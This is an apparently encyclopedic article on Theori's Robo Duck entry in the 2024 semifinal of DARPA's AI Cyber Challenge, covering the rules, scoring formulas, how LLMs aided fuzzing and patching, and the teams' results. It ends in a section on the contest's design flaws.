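# Theori's Robo Duck in the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

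## The semifinal's task and Theori's entry

Robo Duck is a program that the security firm Theori wrote to find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. It was Theori's entry in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. In August 2024, at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in Las Vegas, Theori became one of seven teams to qualify for the final, which was held a year later.

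Every team had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities with no human involved. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set total prizes at $29.5 million, including $2 million for each team that got through the semifinal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied technology and advice. In *SoK*, a study of the whole competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 entrants. Shortly before the semifinal, DARPA (2024) said it had received nearly 40 systems.

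DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. Its organisers wrote hundreds of programs for the event and gave the competing systems only the compiled machine code, which lacks much of what a reader of the source would rely on. But as Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) points out, each program was self-contained and ready to run, which made the task easier. In AIxCC, the systems got source code, but it came from real open-source projects of up to a gigabyte, and an input might have to pass through a network stack or a file system before it reached the relevant code.

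Patching also changed from the Cyber Grand Challenge. Team Atlanta, a rival finalist with several veterans of that contest, recalls that a system there could sometimes block an attack by adding a generic defence to every function, without knowing where the flaw was. In AIxCC, a patch had to remove a particular flaw and leave the program's behaviour intact.

### What a system had to submit

Every team's system received the same challenge projects, which were modified copies of real open-source programs into which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) limited the vulnerabilities to C and Java code, with a large share of them being memory-handling errors.

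Each project came as a Git repository, which records successive changes to source code as commits. The organisers replaced the project's real history with one very large initial commit, followed by a series of commits of their own. Only the later commits counted. Some were harmless and others introduced a vulnerability, never more than one per commit, and the systems were not given the number of vulnerabilities to find. The systems therefore had much less to search than the whole code base, but they could not examine the commits alone, since a change that looks harmless in isolation may be dangerous in combination with code elsewhere.

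The project also came with one or more harnesses, small programs that each feed supplied input into one part of the software under test. The harnesses therefore determined which parts of the project a system could reach. The organisers used sanitizers to decide whether an input had triggered a vulnerability. A sanitizer reports a specific kind of error, such as a write past the end of a buffer, while the program runs. This is fairly clear-cut for C, because a write outside a buffer is always a mistake. Java was harder, as Team Atlanta noticed when it looked at Jenkins, a Java server that builds and tests software automatically. Jenkins is meant to run commands, so somebody has to define when running one counts as an attack. For Java, the organisers chose the sanitizers from Jazzer, an existing testing tool.

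A system that believed it had found something sent in three items together:

- a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which is an input that, passed through a harness, makes a sanitizer report the vulnerability;
- the bug-inducing commit, which is the recorded change to the source code that introduced it;
- the sanitizer that the system expected to raise the report.

The scoring server ran the input and checked whether it triggered the right sanitizer. If the finding scored, the server returned an identifier for that vulnerability, which the system needed to submit a patch. A wrong or duplicate finding lowered the team's score.

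The patch was a list of lines to remove and add. It had to apply cleanly to the latest version of the source, the project had to build with it, the sanitizer had to report no errors on the inputs that had triggered the vulnerability, and the software had to pass its functionality tests. Some of these tests came with the project, and the organisers kept others hidden to catch patches that passed the visible tests but broke something else. The server reported only failures to apply or build, so a system got no feedback on whether its repair had worked. DARPA also banned some obvious cheats, such as switching off the sanitizer, or fixing a bug in which a program frees the same memory twice by deleting every call that frees memory.

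A working input is more reliable evidence of a vulnerability than a language model's judgment of the code. In *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) and the Needle Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, Pearce, Landers and Wheeler (2024) asked ten language models, about 73 times each, whether a Linux kernel function with a known vulnerability was vulnerable. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, although the nominally weaker Claude 3 Sonnet did so 58 times. The high scores overstate the models' ability, because the test contained no safe function and a model that calls everything vulnerable would also have scored perfectly. The vulnerability was also probably in the training data of many of the models. Neither problem arises when a system has to supply an input that sets off a sanitizer.

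However, the demand for a PoV favoured some techniques. Team Atlanta had spent its first months on static analysis, which means looking for bugs by examining source code without running it. When it learned that a PoV meant an input that makes the program fail, it moved its effort to fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. When a fuzzer finds a bug, it has already produced such an input. Systems could also patch only the bugs they had proved themselves, so a system that was good at repair but poor at discovery had nothing to repair. Zhang and colleagues list this as one of two design flaws in the semifinal that the organisers corrected for the final.

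The other two items in the submission, the commit and the sanitizer, made up what DARPA called a proof of understanding. Earlier in the preparations, teams had expected to name the type of weakness by its category in the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) list. But these categories overlap. The same flaw can count as a heap buffer overflow, an out-of-bounds write or a failure to validate input, depending on whether one describes the symptom or the cause. Trail of Bits, another security firm in the contest, worried in its response to the draft rules, *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, that the scoring would reject correct findings over such distinctions. A commit is much easier to check because it either introduced the vulnerability or did not.

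### The Linux example

The first of DARPA's published practice projects, called exemplars, shows the whole sequence. The AIxCC organisers took version 6.1.54 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and put back CVE-2021-43267, a vulnerability disclosed and fixed in 2021. It is in the code for a protocol that machines in a cluster use to exchange messages. The kernel accepted an encryption key from another machine and copied it into memory without properly checking that the key's stated length fit the space set aside for it.

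In the exemplar's artificial history, one commit reintroduces this flaw and the others are harmless. A system would have to identify that bug-inducing commit. The organisers supplied a harness that passes data to the networking code, and a sample input, the PoV, that makes a sanitizer report the error. They also supplied two patches that stop the report. One removes the flaw and keeps the feature working, but the other breaks the feature and fails the functionality tests. The accompanying instructions show how to make the same mistake by hand. Deleting three lines from the faulty file stops the sanitizer's report, but the tests then fail because the kernel no longer handles a legitimate key correctly.

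A system in the semifinal would have had no sample input and no model patch, and the hard part was finding an input that triggered the vulnerability. Google (2024) adapted a standard fuzzer to this exemplar, but even after hours it could not easily find the vulnerability unless it started from inputs close to one that triggered it.

### Which projects the teams knew beforehand

DARPA (2024) used five projects in the semifinal: the Linux kernel, Jenkins, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3 and Apache Tika, a Java program that extracts text and data from many file formats. In its procedures, DARPA had promised only that Linux and Jenkins would appear "at a minimum". Nginx seems not to have been a surprise, since Team Atlanta lists it among the projects it already knew and calls only SQLite3 and Tika new. Nginx was probably the last exemplar, which the timetable scheduled for 14 June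 2024, because Team Atlanta says the Nginx harness format was settled that month.

Two of the semifinal's five projects were unknown to the teams beforehand, which affects how far its results carry over to unfamiliar software. Trail of Bits had warned that teams would tune their systems to projects announced in advance, and asked DARPA to draw at least 65% of the challenges from secret projects, a share the semifinal did not reach. The firm also asked DARPA to avoid old vulnerabilities, because the models' training data very likely covered them. DARPA partly met this request, as its procedures specified that fewer than a third of the planted vulnerabilities would derive from existing ones. The Linux exemplar, which used a well-documented bug from 2021, was therefore not typical of what the systems would face.

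### Time, machines and models

Each system had four hours per challenge project. It worked on one project at a time, and the organisers wiped its working storage between rounds, so it could not carry anything over between projects. It had three computers to itself. DARPA specified that each would match or closely resemble a machine with 64 virtual processor cores on an AMD EPYC 9004 chip, 256 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 terabytes of fast storage. This hardware is respectable for ordinary work but rather limited for fuzzing something like the Linux kernel, which takes a long time just to build and start.

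For language models a system could spend $100 per project. All requests went through a relay that the organisers controlled, and teams could use only models on a fixed list. The organisers' instructions, which Theori later republished with its code, give that list in a version they still called tentative:

| Provider | Models for generating text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
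| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro |

The list also included a few embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. The newest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a version date of 20 June 2024, less than four weeks before teams had to submit their systems.

Theori estimated that just feeding the Linux kernel's source to Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest model available, would cost around $130, which was more than the $100 budget. At Haiku's price of $0.25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read), that is roughly 520 million tokens. The organisers also capped the rate of use. Haiku's cap was 100,000 tokens a minute, or 24 million in four hours, so a system could have put less than 5% of the kernel through it before time ran out, at a cost of about $6. With the cheap models, the rate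 cap and the four-hour limit were therefore tighter constraints than the budget. Any workable entry had to choose which parts of the code to show a model.

Teams could not bring models they had trained or tuned themselves, because DARPA wanted to learn what its partner companies' general-purpose models could do and to keep computing resources equal. The ban disrupted the plans of Team Atlanta, which had begun to tune its own models on code and bug fixes. The systems had no internet access apart from the relay to the models, so everything else a system needed had to be in the package its team submitted by 15 July 2024. After that date the team could not touch the system, even to restart it if it crashed on an unexpected file in August.

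### How Theori came to enter

Theori, a firm based in Austin, Texas, entered AIxCC late and with a small team. DARPA had first planned to fund some competitors in advance through a Funded Track. In December 2023 it replaced this with a Small Business Track, which paid up to seven firms $1 million each based on written proposals. Theori did not seek advance funding because it thought there was not yet enough information to write a proposal it believed in. This is plausible, since small businesses had to submit their proposals by 15 January 2024 and DARPA did not publish the final procedures until 29 March.

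The other way to enter was the Open Track, which provided no advance funding and closed on 30 April. Each team had to submit a paper on its methods, tools and expected results. DARPA did not score these papers but could reject any that didn't meet its guidelines. Theori submitted a draft near the deadline, and DARPA accepted it in May. The firm was busy with other work and uncertain about the contest, so it assigned two highly experienced employees.

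Theori had at most eleven weeks to write its semifinal code, which it describes as "(hastily) written in May to July of 2024". In that time the system also had to pass the organisers' automatic checks, which opened on 30 May. Trial runs against the published exemplars were available from 21 June. For comparison, Trail of Bits, which won one of the $1 million awards, had 19 engineers work on its system, Buttercup, for about three months (Trail of Bits, 2024).

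Theori's late start may have spared it some wasted work. Trail of Bits found that new rules from DARPA often forced it to redo parts of its system, and Team Atlanta, which had been working since October 2023, built several components that later decisions made unnecessary. By the time Theori began, DARPA had settled that a finding needed a failing input and a commit, and had banned custom models, though the harness formats kept changing until June. This doesn't make up for having too few people, but it means that comparing team sizes or months worked somewhat overstates the gap.

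The two employees could also draw on their colleagues' experience. Theori's staff had competed for over a decade in capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles, each hiding a token that proves the solution. The most prestigious contest takes place at DEF CON, and a joint team that included Theori's players won it for the third year running in the same week as the AIxCC semifinal. Theori also employed members of the team that had won the Cyber Grand Challenge.

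One person with that background is Tyler Nighswander, who led Theori's team in the 2025 final. As a student at Carnegie Mellon University, Nighswander was an early member of the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, a hacking team formed there in 2009. According to AIS3's *Summer School 講師介紹*, the lecturers' page of a Taiwanese security course, Nighswander captained the team from 2011 to 2013 and led it to its first victory at DEF CON. After earning degrees in physics and computer science and briefly pursuing a doctorate in quantum computing, Nighswander worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge at ForAllSecure, Carnegie Mellon professor David Brumley's company. ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won that contest in 2016. Theori's 2024 account does not name the two employees who wrote the semifinal entry, and leading the 2025 team is not evidence that Nighswander was one of them.

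## How Robo Duck found and patched vulnerabilities in 2024

Theori described the semifinal version of Robo Duck in a blog post on 23 September 2024, about six weeks after the contest. The post, which Theori called a high-level overview, names no individual author and appeared under the account of Xint, Theori's security product. Theori has since released the semifinal source code and the technical report it sent to DARPA after the event. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the code and to the other finalists' semifinal entries.

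Robo Duck combined language models with static analysis and with dynamic analysis, which looks for bugs by running the program, as in fuzzing. Theori wrote that its limited computing resources and the contest's design led it to use the models mainly to make these existing methods more effective. The models had a smaller role than in the LLM-first design that Theori (2025) described a year later, in which language models do every main step.

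### Why a model could not simply read the code

The simplest way to use a language model would be to give it all the source code and ask for the bugs. One obstacle is the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The largest context window in 2024 held two million tokens, but the Gemini model that offered it was not available in the contest. The Linux kernel has roughly 520 million tokens, enough to fill that window 260 times.

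Many bugs depend on two pieces of code that are far apart, such as one function that allocates memory and another that writes to it, so splitting the kernel into 260 pieces and asking a model about each in turn could miss them. A context window that holds 1/260 of the kernel covers only about one in 67,600 of the possible pairs of locations in the code. Showing a model every pair together would take at least 67,600 full windows, which would cost about $34,000 even with the cheapest model in the contest.

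Theori also noted that a model's performance tends to drop as its context window fills up, so the model may miss a bug even when the input contains all the relevant code.

Even at that price, the whole $100 allowance would have bought only about three-quarters of a single reading of the kernel, and left nothing for writing test inputs or patches. Nor could a system have got around the rate cap on the cheapest model by spreading the work over several. By the limits in the organisers' instructions, which Theori republished with its code, all the OpenAI and Anthropic text models running at full speed for four hours could have taken in about 274 million tokens, just over half the kernel. (The organisers had not yet set the limits for Google's models.)

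The other simple approach is to show the model each commit separately. This is much cheaper, and since only the organisers' later commits counted, it would cover every change that could have introduced a planted bug. But a commit often lacks the information needed to judge it. Suppose a commit shortens a buffer from 64 bytes to 32. The change is harmless if every function that uses the buffer writes at most 16 bytes, but it introduces a vulnerability if a function in another file writes 48. The changed lines are identical in both cases. Theori gave removing a length check and adding a new function as further examples.

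*Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of research on machine-learning tools for finding vulnerabilities, gives some independent support for this. It reports that existing tools, including those based on language models, have trouble telling vulnerable code from its patched version. Judging a commit is much the same task, because it also means deciding whether the difference between two nearly identical versions matters. The survey also reports cases in which a model classified code correctly but gave a wrong explanation, and the reverse, which is another reason not to trust a model's judgment without a working input.

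### Combining models with older techniques

Static analysis and fuzzing have weaknesses that a language model might help with. Static analysis can cover code that no test runs, but it produces many false alarms, and Google pointed out that it is also poor at showing whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. Fuzzing gives few false alarms because it makes the program fail, but it can spend hours on inputs that the program rejects at the first check. Symbolic execution, which Theori also considered, treats the input as an unknown and solves for the values that would lead to a given point in the program. This can get past checks that stop a fuzzer, but the number of possible paths grows very quickly in large programs.

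Theori's post does not go through Robo Duck's bug finding step by step. It lists several ways in which models can help with the work in general, without saying which of them Robo Duck used:

- generating test cases;
- writing new or more specific harnesses for a fuzzer;
- changing the source code to remove obstacles that stop a fuzzer;
- triaging bugs, which means sorting reports to see which are real and which are duplicates;
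- calling tools that the developer defines.

Theori published two more posts that month that explain some of these ideas through other people's research. *Offensive Security with Large Language Models (1)* (2024) uses Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen as its example for harnesses. Google already ran a large fuzzing service for open-source projects, but people had to write the harnesses by hand, and it reached only around 30% of the code. OSS-Fuzz-Gen gives a model a list of a library's functions and asks for a harness that calls them. If the harness does not compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. Once the harness runs, the system measures how much code the fuzzer reaches and asks the model for improvements. Coverage rose by 31% for TinyXML2, a small library that reads XML files, and by between 1% and 10% for other projects.

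New harnesses would have been less useful in the semifinal than in ordinary testing, because a PoV had to pass through one of the organisers' harnesses. A bug found through a new harness would score only if the system could build a second input that reached the same code through an official one. The same problem arises when a system edits the source to help a fuzzer. For instance, if a program rejects every file whose checksum is wrong, removing the check lets the fuzzer explore the code behind it. But the original program still has the check, so the system must correct the checksum in any input it finds before submitting it.

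Theori's example of tool use was Project Naptime, from Google's security research group Project Zero. Naptime gives a model a code browser, a debugger, a Python environment for writing scripts and a way to report results. The model can then read a function, guess at a bug, write an input to test the guess and revise it when the input fails. Project Zero improved on earlier results by up to 20 times on Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes finding and exploiting memory errors. The method can also avoid the context problem, because the model looks up only the code it needs. But as Theori noted, Naptime had succeeded on small, isolated challenges, and large real programs were still much harder.

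Theori's *Offensive Security with Large Language Models (2)* (2024) covers static analysis. Many static analysis tools trace data from a source, where outside input enters the program, to a sink, where that input could do damage. The tools need to know which functions are sources and sinks, and somebody usually has to label those in outside libraries by hand and check them again after each update. In the research the paper describes, a language model labelled the functions, the standard tool CodeQL used the labels to search the code, and the model then reviewed CodeQL's reports to remove false alarms. Theori said it was studying how models could make its own researchers more productive, but did not connect this method with Robo Duck.

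### From a failing input to a full submission

Once a system has an input that makes a sanitizer report an error, it can work out the other two items of the submission, the sanitizer's name and the commit that introduced the bug, with little or no help from a language model. In the method Google described, the system runs the input, reads the sanitizer's name from the error report, and finds the commit by bisection. It builds the version in the middle of the project's history and runs the input on it. If the program fails, the bug was introduced at that commit or earlier, and otherwise it was introduced later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so a history of 100 commits needs about seven builds.

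Bisection also helps remove duplicates. A fuzzer often produces hundreds of failing inputs that trigger the same bug, and the rules, as reproduced by Theori, allowed only one successful finding per commit. A system that traced two inputs to the same commit could therefore discard one, even if their error reports looked quite different.

The rest of the submission therefore depends on the failing input, because without one there is nothing to bisect and no sanitizer report to read. Theori also supported the requirement because its staff audit code for clients, and a tool that supplies a working input with every report doesn't waste their time on false alarms.

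### Writing a patch

Robo Duck used language models to write its patches. It gave the model the faulty code and asked for a new version that removed the security bug but otherwise behaved the same way. Although this is simple in principle, Theori found it "substantially more difficult than we anticipated" to make it work reliably.

Part of the difficulty was deciding how the model should return its fix. It can output the whole file with the fix included, but source files can be thousands of lines long and may use up the context window. Models also make small accidental changes when they copy text. A model that copies each line correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce a 20-line function perfectly about 98% of the time, but a 2,000-line file only about 14% of the time. Some of the mistakes would stop the program from compiling, and others could change its behaviour without warning in code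 unrelated to the bug.

Alternatively, the model can return only a small section or a diff, the list of changed lines that the contest required for patches, which leaves much less to copy. But a diff normally includes a few unchanged lines around the edit to show where it belongs, and if the model gets one of them wrong, the standard tools may be unable to place the change. The usual diff format also includes line numbers, and models are bad at counting lines. These errors are easy to detect because a diff that does not apply fails immediately, whereas an unwanted change in a rewritten file may go unnoticed.

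Theori's 2024 post explains this choice but does not say what Theori decided. For the 2025 final, Theori had its models write diffs and placed them with a sequence alignment function, which finds the lines in the file that most closely match those in the diff. A patch could therefore still work if the model made a small copying error. Theori said that this patch generator was "largely written in mid 2024". Since the firm wrote its semifinal entry between May and July of that year, Robo Duck probably handled patches similarly in the semifinal.

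A system could also try to patch without a language model. As Google noted, the obvious repair for a bug introduced by a known commit is to undo the commit. But the commit may also contain legitimate changes that the functionality tests require. Google suggested delta debugging, which repeatedly tries smaller parts of a change to find the part that causes the bug. This works well if the bug and the useful changes are on separate lines. If the commit adds a feature that itself contains the bug, the fix requires new code.

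### Checking a patch

The organisers gave every project a small script with the same basic commands to build the project, run its public tests, and run a given input through a harness. Robo Duck could therefore check a patch for any project in much the same way. It confirmed that the patched program compiled and passed the public tests, and reran the inputs that had triggered the bug to see whether they still did. It always had at least one such input because the rules did not allow a patch without an accepted PoV.

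These checks can miss a patch that stops the known input without removing the flaw. Team Atlanta also tested its patches by running the PoV again, and it called those that passed only "likely correct" for this reason. It gives the example of a patch that wraps the entry point of a Java program in code that catches every error. The program no longer fails visibly, but the faulty code is still there. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers made such patches riskier in the final by testing each patch against the PoVs from all the teams. A patch that blocked one team's input but left the flaw open to another's would then fail.

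A patch can also remove the flaw but break something else, and the hidden tests were meant to catch this. For example, a program might fail when a user name is longer than 64 characters. A patch that rejects every name over 32 characters would stop the failure, and it would also pass the public tests if they used only short names. A hidden test with a 50-character name would expose the mistake, but Robo Duck could neither run such a test nor learn its result.

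Theori acknowledged that its check only partly tested whether a patch kept the program's functionality. More public tests would reduce the risk of breaking it but would not remove that risk, because a program's correct behaviour is often not written down anywhere. In the example, the 64-character limit might be deliberate or accidental, and a human programmer would have to ask the software's maintainers which it was.

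### Running without supervision

Theori thought robustness was perhaps the most important requirement for an automatic system in a competition, because good bug finding is useless if the system crashes in the first minute. Robo Duck had to handle source code its developers had never seen, as well as language model answers that were sometimes malformed or referred to things that did not exist.

During development, programmers usually want software to stop as soon as something unexpected happens, so they can see the error close to its cause and fix it. They add assertions, which halt the program if a condition they rely on turns out to be false. In the semifinal, nobody was allowed to step in and fix errors, so halting would have wasted the rest of the four hours. Theori therefore had Robo Duck return the most useful result it could and carry on.

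Suppose part of such a system prompts a model to list ten suspicious functions, and the answer contains eight real functions, one that does not exist and one line of nonsense. A strict program would halt at the first invalid entry, but a program following Theori's rule would forward the eight usable names and continue.

The drawback is that errors can spread when a program silently accepts a bad result. Later parts may waste hours on it, and during development this also hides bugs that the programmer should fix. The risk was smaller in the semifinal than in most software because the system could run every input before submitting it. A wrong guess about a suspicious function would waste time and money, but it would not produce a false report as long as this last check worked. Patches had less protection because their checks were incomplete.

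Theori wrote Robo Duck in Python, which is quick to develop in but increased the risk of failures while the system was running. Python is dynamically typed, so it does not check beforehand that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects. If a function should return a list but in rare cases returns nothing, the program may run normally for hours and fail only when that case occurs. Some other languages catch many such mistakes before the program starts. Theori had little time for testing, so it kept the architecture simple and modular, and its staff audited their own code much as they would a client's, looking especially for faults that could stop the whole system from making progress.

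The contest environment could also cause failures. According to the organisers' instructions, which Theori republished, the project's folder might be read-only, so a system had to make its own copy before building or patching anything. The public Linux project started the patched kernel in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, inside the isolated container that held the project's tools. The organisers let teams configure a component to restart automatically after a crash, which helps with occasional faults. Restarting does not help if the component crashes on the same file every time, so a system also has to be able to skip that task.

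Zhang and colleagues report that teams had to do a lot of engineering work to support each project separately, which they consider a flaw in the semifinal's design. For the final, the organisers switched to the project format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Some of Theori's 2024 work on robustness therefore addressed conditions specific to the semifinal, although unreliable model output would remain a problem.

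### The published Nginx results

After the semifinal, the organisers gave Theori the vulnerabilities and patches that Robo Duck had submitted, but not the full record of what the system had done. Theori published the results for the web server Nginx, the only one of the five challenge projects that the organisers had released at the time. According to *Direction for Detection*, the Nginx project contained 14 planted vulnerabilities, and researchers have since used it to test other tools.

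Anyone can use the released project to run Robo Duck's inputs against the vulnerable version of Nginx, apply its patches and see whether the errors stop. It is much harder to establish how the system produced those inputs and patches. An input that a language model wrote may look the same as one that a fuzzer found, and Theori did not have the logs needed to distinguish them when it wrote its post. The Nginx results are good evidence of what Robo Duck could do as a whole, but not of how much the language models contributed.

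## How the semifinal was scored and what the teams achieved

The organisers combined each team's results on all five challenge projects into a single score. The formula in DARPA's scoring guide is:

Team score = diversity multiplier × accuracy multiplier × f(D, R)

Here D is the number of vulnerabilities a system proved, R is the number it repaired, and the function f converts these counts into points. The diversity multiplier rewarded systems that could handle several kinds of weakness, and the accuracy multiplier penalised wrong submissions. Every planted vulnerability was worth the same, however hard it was to find.

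### Points for finding and repairing

Each finding and each patch scored either 1 or 0. A finding scored 1 if the PoV triggered the sanitizer that the system had named. A patch scored 1 if it passed every functionality test and stopped the sanitizer's report. DARPA had planned to score patches on code formatting as well, but dropped this before the semifinal.

The function f treats the two totals differently:

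f(D, R) = α × log₁₀(1 + D/α) + β × R

DARPA did not publish the constants α and β in the guide. The logarithm makes each finding worth less than the one before, while every repair adds the same amount. For example, if α were 10 and β were 1, ten findings would earn 3.0 points and twenty would earn 4.8, whereas ten repairs would earn 10 points and twenty 20. Trail of Bits (2024) put a repair's value at roughly three times a finding's, which is consistent with constants like these. DARPA gave more weight to repair because it wanted people to accept the systems after the competition.

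These formulas date from March 2024. DARPA revised the guide on 19 April but changed only technical specifications, such as those for the computers. That version remained in use until AIxCC (2025) replaced it with a new guide for the final.

### The diversity multiplier

The diversity multiplier ranged from 1 to 2. It depended on the number of CWE classes in which a system had found at least one vulnerability, and the number in which it had patched at least one:

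Diversity multiplier = 1 + log(1 + classes found) / (2 × log(1 + classes in play)) + log(1 + classes patched) / (2 × log(1 + classes in play))

Suppose there are seven classes in play, as in DARPA's own illustration. A system that finds three and patches one gets 1 + 0.333 + 0.167 = 1.5. Some other combinations are:

| Classes found | Classes patched | Diversity multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
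| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.83 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.00 |

The first class a system finds adds as much as the next two together, or the last four.

A varied set of findings could therefore beat a larger but narrower one. With α again at 10 and β at 1, a system that makes no errors scores 6.7 if it finds six vulnerabilities in the same class and patches three of them. It scores 6.9 if it finds and patches only three, each in a different class.

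### The accuracy multiplier

The accuracy multiplier started at 1 and fell as wrong submissions accumulated. If w is the number of wrong submissions, it equals:

Accuracy multiplier = φ × σ((δ − w) / μ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constant δ sets where the curve is steepest, μ sets how steep it is, and φ scales it so that a system with no errors gets a multiplier of 1. DARPA left these values open in the guide too. If δ were 20 and μ were 5, ten wrong submissions would reduce the multiplier to 0.90, twenty to 0.51 and thirty to 0.12. The first error would reduce the score by 0.4%, and the twentieth would reduce the remaining score by about 9%.

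The penalty was meant to stop systems from guessing, for instance by submitting the same input with every commit in turn. Four kinds of submission counted as errors: a finding that showed no vulnerability, a duplicate finding, a patch that scored 0, and a second patch for the same vulnerability. Badly formatted submissions did not count as errors. The server did not report whether a patch had worked, so sending a better one always meant taking a penalty without knowing whether it would improve the score.

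The multiplier covered a team's submissions on all projects together, so a run of bad guesses on Jenkins would also have reduced the value of its work on Nginx. Speed did not affect the score and mattered only as the last of four tie-breakers. The first was the number of successful patches.

### What the systems found and patched

Together, the systems found 22 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Eleven patches were for C and four for Java. That announcement did not include the number planted, but a year later Andrew Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, gave it as 59 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The systems had therefore found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%. They took two hours on average to produce a patch.

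Finding the vulnerabilities was the main obstacle. Together, the teams' systems found only 22 of the 59, but they patched 15 of those 22.

Jeff Diecks (2024), in *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI's Potential*, argued that the 15 patches showed the systems' value to open-source maintainers, who already have more reported problems than they can investigate. A report saves them effort if it includes a fix and an input that triggers the bug. Diecks worked for the Open Source Security Foundation, an adviser to the competition, so he was not a neutral observer. The patches had at least passed hidden tests that the systems never saw. One of Team Atlanta's patches stopped the failure and passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones.

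The results varied a lot between projects. DARPA reported that the systems found vulnerabilities in all five and patched some in four. David Wheeler (2024) wrote on a security mailing list that, according to DARPA's online dashboard, the systems had found and fixed many of the vulnerabilities in Nginx and a few in most of the other projects, but had struggled with the Linux kernel. Nginx had 14 of the 59 planted vulnerabilities, so the success rate in the other four projects was probably well below 37%.

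Linux was almost certainly the project without a patch. Team Atlanta had the impression that no system had "functioned properly" on it, although at least one must have found something there if DARPA's count is right. This was a poor result for Team Atlanta, which had put most of its engineering into the kernel and whose system could find and patch the vulnerability in the Linux exemplar. An unfamiliar harness does not seem to have been the problem, since the team believed that the semifinal used only one Linux harness, similar to the exemplar's.

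The kernel's size is a more likely explanation. Team Atlanta put the kernel at 20 million lines of code and Apache Tika at about 200,000, but a system had four hours for each. Team Atlanta suggested allowing more time for larger projects.

The systems also did better in C than in Java. One vulnerability planted in Jenkins was a backdoor that let an attacker run operating system commands, but only under specific conditions that random inputs are unlikely to meet. Team Atlanta's Java system also struggled with Tika, perhaps because Tika opens files embedded in other files, and then any files embedded in those.

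### The real bug in SQLite3

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a bug in SQLite3 that the organisers had not planted. According to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the bug was in the full-text search code, which reads a list of options in pairs, each a name followed by a value. If a user gave a name without a value, SQLite3 still tried to read the value, one place past the end of the list. It found a null pointer there and crashed when it tried to use that pointer.

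Atlantis took about 15 minutes to write and check a patch that tests whether the value exists before reading it. For comparison, Team Atlanta gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the faulty function and the crash report in a single simple prompt. The model's patch prevented the crash but still let the code read past the end of the list. SQLite's developers committed their own fix on 6 August 2024, five days before DARPA announced the results.

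The bug earned Team Atlanta no points. DARPA's guide had promised full points for real vulnerabilities only in the later commits that were in scope, and a bug in SQLite3's existing code was probably part of the large initial commit. Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers might find the bug trivial, but Google Project Zero (2024) said it inspired a test of SQLite with Big Sleep, the successor to Project Naptime. In October, Big Sleep found a more serious memory error that an attacker could have exploited.

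### Theori's claim to first place

Seven teams reached the final and received $2 million each: Theori, 42-b3yond-6ug, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Lacrosse, Shellphish, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. According to the AIxCC dashboard, a finalist had to have found more than one vulnerability, in more than one class. Two findings may therefore have been enough for seventh place.

Theori says that Robo Duck came first among all the entries, with the most achievements and the most classes of bug. Achievements were badges that the organisers displayed during the event for being the first to find or patch a vulnerability. If each vulnerability had one badge for the first find and one for the first patch, the teams earned 37 in total. Trail of Bits reported nine, six of them for patches, and Team Atlanta reported six, five of them for findings. That leaves 22 for everyone else, so Theori could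 well have had the ten or more it needed to have the most.

However, badges did not measure points, since a system that was second to find every vulnerability would have earned full points for all of them and no badges. The number of classes is closer to the score because it determined half of the diversity bonus, but it does not measure how many vulnerabilities a system repaired or how many errors it made.

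DARPA did not publish a ranking of the seven finalists. It listed them alphabetically in its announcement and on the dashboard, where a table showed which kinds of vulnerability each had found or patched. Carney's slides from August 2025 also listed the semifinal teams alphabetically, though they gave a full breakdown of scores for the final. Trail of Bits wrote just after the semifinal that it did not know the exact scores. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' database for the final, do not rank the semifinal teams.

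Theori repeated its claim to first place a year later in a press release, which TechNode Global published as *Theori Wins $1.5 Million Prize at DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The claim is plausible, since the organisers may have told Theori its rank privately and nothing in the other teams' accounts contradicts it, but Theori is the only source for it.

The press release also put the field at over 100 teams, and CyberScoop's *DARPA competition shows promise of using AI to find and patch bugs* gives 90. Both figures probably include teams that registered but did not submit a system, though neither source explains its count. Trail of Bits counted 39, which matches the "nearly 40" systems that DARPA said it received and tested. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 42 may include a few teams that never delivered a system the organisers could run. About 40 is the right number for judging Theori's result,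 since that is how many systems DARPA ran.

### Two flaws in the design

Both design flaws that Zhang and colleagues identify affect how to interpret a ranking. A system could patch only vulnerabilities it had itself proved, so its number of patches depended on how many it found. For example, a system that can repair 80% of the vulnerabilities it knows about but finds only three would repair 2.4 on average, while one that can repair half but finds eight would repair four. The second system produces more patches even though it is worse at writing them.

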